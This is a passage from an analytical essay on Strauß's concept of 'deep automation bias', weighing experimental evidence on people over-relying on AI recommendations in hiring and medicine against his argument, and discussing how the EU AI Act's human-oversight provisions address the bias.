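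Individual employees have even less power. Stamboliev (2024), in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, agrees with the researcher Bran Knowles that most people have little realistic opportunity to stop AI, and doubts that explaining AI systems can provide the transparency society needs. This lack of power is a serious problem for critical AI literacy, which includes deciding not to use a system, because an employee may correctly judge a system unsuitable and still have to use it. Works councils, which Strauß emphasizes, partly address this because they can make demands that an individual can't, but they don't help job seekers who use a public chatbot. The EU's AI Act also relies on human oversight and, according to Laux and Ruschemeier in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias.

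Reviewers may also lose the ability to review over time. The management writer Peter Drucker held that in knowledge work "the task does not program the worker". Strauß asks whether AI could reverse this by making people follow steps set by an algorithm. A recruiter who spends years approving scores may forget how to assess an application. An Austrian parliament brief on AI and deskilling (the loss of skills) cites Strauß's 2024 report and describes the evidence on AI's labour market effects as contradictory. If deskilling does occur, the procedure will work best in its first few years, while reviewers still remember how to do the job themselves.

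The first check remains a difficulty. Strauß says that deep learning is opaque even to experts, so a strict test of explicability would rule out almost every system that worries him, as well as the medical imaging he praises in 2024. In 2021 he allows some flexibility by requiring only that a system be explicable in a way that suits its context. By 2024 he stresses that doctors can check an image by looking at it. This is a better test because it concerns the system's answer rather than how the system works. The legal researchers at FernUniversität in Hagen likewise treat verifiability as the minimum requirement for human oversight.

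### When the output exceeds the reviewer's expertise

A doctor can check an AI's outline of a tumour because the doctor could have drawn it. In the 2024 report, Strauß assumes that AI will mostly do work that people could do themselves and can therefore check. He writes that AI suits routine tasks, that for now it is of little or no use for complex tasks, which have no predefined route to a solution, and that it cannot produce new knowledge.

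The claim about complex tasks is hard to reconcile with one of Strauß's own examples. He reports that a specialised AI system helped researchers discover new protein structures in 2020, and that the discovery won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. He could reply that people had defined the task and still had to interpret the results. But few biologists would call the work routine, so the distinction between routine and complex tasks is a poor guide to what AI can do.

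The claim about knowledge is harder to refute because it rests on a definition. Strauß takes from Davenport and colleagues the idea that knowledge is information combined with experience, context, interpretation and reflection. He argues that a machine has no experience and cannot reflect, so whatever it produces is only information. By this definition, a protein structure that an AI system finds becomes knowledge only when a biologist interprets it. People can use the word that way, but then the claim doesn't describe what AI can do. Strauß goes further, adding that AI only combines and processes existing information. In some sense every scientist does that, and he also mentions in his report that researchers used AI to discover ancient ground drawings at Nazca in Peru.

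People can sometimes check work that they could not have done themselves. In mathematics, a program called Lean tests every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules, so it can confirm a proof written by an opaque AI system even if nobody knows how the system found it. Under Strauß's procedure, the system would fail the explicability check, but its proof would pass the validity check more securely than if a human referee had reviewed it. People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. They also still want to understand why the theorem is true, but they can do that afterwards.

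This way of getting around the first check works only where the question is exact and the rules are fixed. No program can prove that an applicant will do a job well or that a career will suit someone. If an AI system became better than recruiters at predicting job performance, a recruiter who disagreed with a score would have no quick way to find out whether it was right. The employer could compare the scores of the people it hired with their performance after a few years, but it would not learn how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

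## How others have used the term and what newer evidence shows

Many researchers now study people who accept AI output without checking it, but few seem to have adopted Strauß's term "deep automation bias". The usual term is still "automation bias", even in work on machine learning.

### A term with few takers

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, come very close to Strauß's central claim without using the term "deep automation bias". They write that automation bias might be more dangerous now because "today's technology provides a higher form of automation than earlier technology". Strauß wrote in 2021 that AI "provides a higher form of automation than other technology" and can therefore reinforce the bias. The similarity may be a coincidence, since none of their 98 references is to his work.

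Segessenmann, Stadelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing deep learning*, describe something similar to Strauß's loop of opacity and trust. Engineers build deep learning systems with much trial and error and can't fully explain why they work so well. Segessenmann and colleagues report that this combination has given some scientists and members of the public an "enchanted perception" of the technology. They propose a research programme for the humanities, whereas Strauß wants a review procedure. They also weaken one of his supporting arguments, because they describe supervised learning, which he ranks as the least automated method, as the most widely used and the main source of deep learning's success.

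The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also discusses the problem under the ordinary term "automation bias." The Austrian parliament's brief on deskilling cites Strauß's 2024 report on AI at work, not his paper on deep automation bias.

A new term usually spreads when it helps researchers measure or predict something, and Strauß gave them no way to measure what makes automation bias "deep". His argument may still be right, but because few researchers use the term, most of the evidence for and against him comes from studies designed to answer other questions.

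### Weak and strong automation bias

The most useful rival concept is the distinction between weak and strong automation bias in *What is wrong with automation bias*, by Perica Jovchevski, Stefan Buijsman and Mark Neerincx of Delft University of Technology. They call the bias weak when people follow a system without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it, and strong when people know of that evidence and follow the system anyway.

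In a 1992 aviation experiment by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist displayed an instruction to shut down the wrong engine during a simulated engine fire. Although the cockpit indicators contradicted the instruction, 75% of pilots followed it, while only 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Pilots who followed the automated checklist without looking at the indicators would have shown weak automation bias, and those who read the indicators and still followed it would have shown the strong form.

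Each form has its own explanation. People may follow the machine to save effort, or they may trust it more than they should. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka and colleagues that found only a weak link between believing that computers make better decisions and following their bad advice. Earlier work by Skitka had found a strong link, but participants in that work could easily get all the relevant information. Skitka's group concluded that attention and effort matter more than belief when information is harder to get.

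This fits poorly with Strauß's loop of opacity and trust. A recruiter who distrusts the software could still accept a bad score at the end of a long day, simply because checking it takes a lot of work.

The two concepts also conflict over what counts as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues consider a user biased only if the user has access to contrary evidence. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction may be biased if the instruments show discrepancies, but not if there is no sign of trouble. By this standard, the recruiter who has only one video and one plausible score shows no automation bias in accepting the score. When a system is harder to check, fewer of its users' mistakes count as automation bias, so the definition excludes the purest cases of deep automation bias.

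They also exclude some mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload from automation bias, while Strauß counts lack of time among the causes. Their example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to list potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some of its suggestions. The three researchers argue that if analysts had no time to verify a target, the resulting deaths are due to wrongful use of the system and not to automation bias.

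Their definition is better for deciding whether to blame an operator, because it covers only people who could have acted differently. A rejected applicant loses the job whether or not the operator could have acted differently, so Strauß's definition is better for deciding whether to use a system. But he uses one term for both overreliance and loss of control, even though loss of control can harm people when every user is alert and sceptical.

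The distinction between the weak and strong forms is much easier to test. An experimenter can plant a wrong recommendation, put the contrary evidence one click away and record who opens it. Participants who accept the recommendation without opening the evidence show the weak form, and those who open it but still accept the recommendation probably show the strong form, although opening a page doesn't prove they understood it.

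An experimenter could test whether "deep" automation bias differs from ordinary automation bias by giving people two systems that make the same mistakes, one open to inspection and one opaque, and seeing whether they accept more mistakes from the opaque one. Studying the effects of a system that keeps changing would take much longer, and testing whether experts lose control of such a system would require expert participants.

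Jovchevski and colleagues propose using software to slow people down, through "reflection machines", which are meant to make operators think about their decisions, and "defeaters", a philosophers' term for considerations that undermine a belief. Strauß relies more on training and regular review. An on-screen prompt has the advantage of appearing when the user is making the decision, but a busy user may learn to click it away.

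### Does opacity increase overreliance?

Many writers on medical AI share Strauß's suspicion. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports a widespread concern that clinicians will treat a black-box system as an authority and feel compelled to follow it, especially under time pressure. This concern is a prediction, not a measurement of how clinicians behave. People also err by relying on algorithms too little. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake may avoid it even when it outperforms human judgement. Users may also be wary of a system that is too complex for them to follow.

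Experiments on automation bias have had mixed results. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers studies of systems that give reasons for their output, counts nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers, who earn more by working fast and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested experts on tasks unlike their real work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. (These subtotals add up to ten, not nine.) All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

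That pattern counts against Strauß, whose main worry is about people at work. If professionals with something at stake show little bias, laboratory studies may exaggerate the danger. The survey also suggests task difficulty as another explanation, which fits his argument better. Four of the studies that found bias asked for forecasts, which are harder to judge than something already in front of the user. But all four used crowd workers, so they can't show whether the bias came from the lack of a stake or the difficulty of the task.

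The positive results also suggest that offering reasons does not by itself remove the bias. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) gives a possible reason. Generative AI explains its answers, and a fluent explanation can make a weak answer more credible, even when the system's inner workings are opaque. This is a problem for the explicability check in Strauß's review procedure, because reviewers might accept a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the system produced the output. Segessenmann and colleagues warn of a related gap between the explanations that researchers provide for deep learning models and the kind people need.

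Automation bias occurs with modern AI, even among specialists. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the recommendations. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

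Findings like these show that automation bias persists with new tools. To find out whether the new tools make it worse, researchers would have to compare them with software that people can inspect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. Opacity could be one part of the interface among others.

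*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports a more relevant experiment, in which 93 students used a simulated AI dashboard to select job applicants. Each student did two tasks, each with ten applicants and up to five correct choices. On the first screen, some students saw a single overall matching score, and the others saw ratings for three key indicators. All of them could click through to more detail.

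In the first task, the students with the single score spent less time on the opening screen, 106 seconds compared with 181. But they did not check the other screens any less, and they chose about as well, with an average of 4.17 correct applicants compared with 4.28. If a less informative output made people complacent, these students should have checked less and chosen worse. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the score gave them too little information, so they looked for more, although their first screen also had less to read.

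The result fits the idea that people check when checking is easy. It is less informative about an opaque system with no details behind the score. A simplified display is also different from a model nobody can interpret.

### Do warnings help?

In the same experiment, Kupfer and colleagues tested two simple remedies. They told one group that the system could make errors and another that its members were responsible for the decision. A control group received neither message.

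The warning about errors made students check more on some measures. In the first task, the warned students visited an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information at the dashboard's second level, compared with 8.3 in the control group. In the second task, they spent 32 seconds on the deepest level, compared with 15 in the control group. The message about responsibility had no significant effect on how much students checked or how well they chose.

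But the warned students did not choose better applicants. They averaged 4.39 correct choices in both tasks, while the control group averaged 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second, and neither difference was significant. The warning did make them more diligent and more satisfied with their own decisions, which they rated at 4.26 points compared with 3.72.

This result counts against the idea that critical awareness is enough, but the experiment was not a strong test of it. The control group already got more than four out of five right, which left little room for improvement. The participants were students who had only ten applicants to consider, and they received a brief message rather than the training Strauß has in mind. Across the experiment, people who checked less also selected fewer correct applicants. Checking may improve selection, or careful people may both check more and select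 better.

Kupfer and colleagues recommend regularly reminding users that the system can fail. They also suggest planting errors in it and pointing out any that users miss, which would give users an experience of being wrong that a warning can't provide.

A larger experiment shows that faults can be hard to notice. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach had 260 people select job applicants online using scores that seemed to come from an algorithm and that participants could change. Some participants received recommendations with a racial bias, and about 60% of them did not report noticing it, even when asked directly.

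That is an example of the undetected mismatch at the centre of Strauß's model. Yet people given the biased algorithm changed more scores than those given the unbiased one. Some were reacting to errors without recognising the pattern behind them. People can therefore partly correct a bias they have not detected, a possibility his model leaves out.

People who reported more negative attitudes towards Turkish people, the group concerned, were more likely to miss the bias. A prejudiced recruiter may therefore miss an algorithm's bias because it matches their own.

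Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also discuss a study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who found no general automation bias. Their participants relied more on an algorithm's negative verdicts when they concerned members of a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. These participants used the algorithm when it suited them, and teaching such people how neural networks work is unlikely to change that. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach hope that greater alertness to these risks will help people notice algorithmic bias, but their experiment did not train anyone to be more alert.

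### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

Pfister (2022) explains in *Automation Bias & the Proposal of the EU-Regulation on AI* that the idea was already in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The Commission published it on 21 April, one day after Strauß's second article appeared, so the article can hardly have influenced the proposal. His 2018 article was available earlier, but the proposal's clause uses the ordinary term "automation bias" and contains nothing distinctive of his concept.

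Laux and Ruschemeier think the weak wording of Article 14 may reflect the state of the science, since researchers have not settled what causes the bias in high-risk uses of AI or how to correct it. This wording creates legal uncertainty. A regulator can check whether a manual contains a warning, but would find it much harder to establish whether a provider has enabled someone to remain aware of their own bias.

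They also object that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A software company can warn a recruiter about overreliance, but only the employer can give the recruiter more time. Some measures may also help without raising awareness of the bias. For example, a program could hide its recommendation until users had entered their own judgement.

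Article 4 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also required providers and organisations using AI to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. This overlaps with what Strauß wants, but it gave employees no right to refuse a system.

Under Article 6, a system can fall outside the high-risk category if it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may over-rely even on a system meant only to support them, as some doctors in Goddard's study did.
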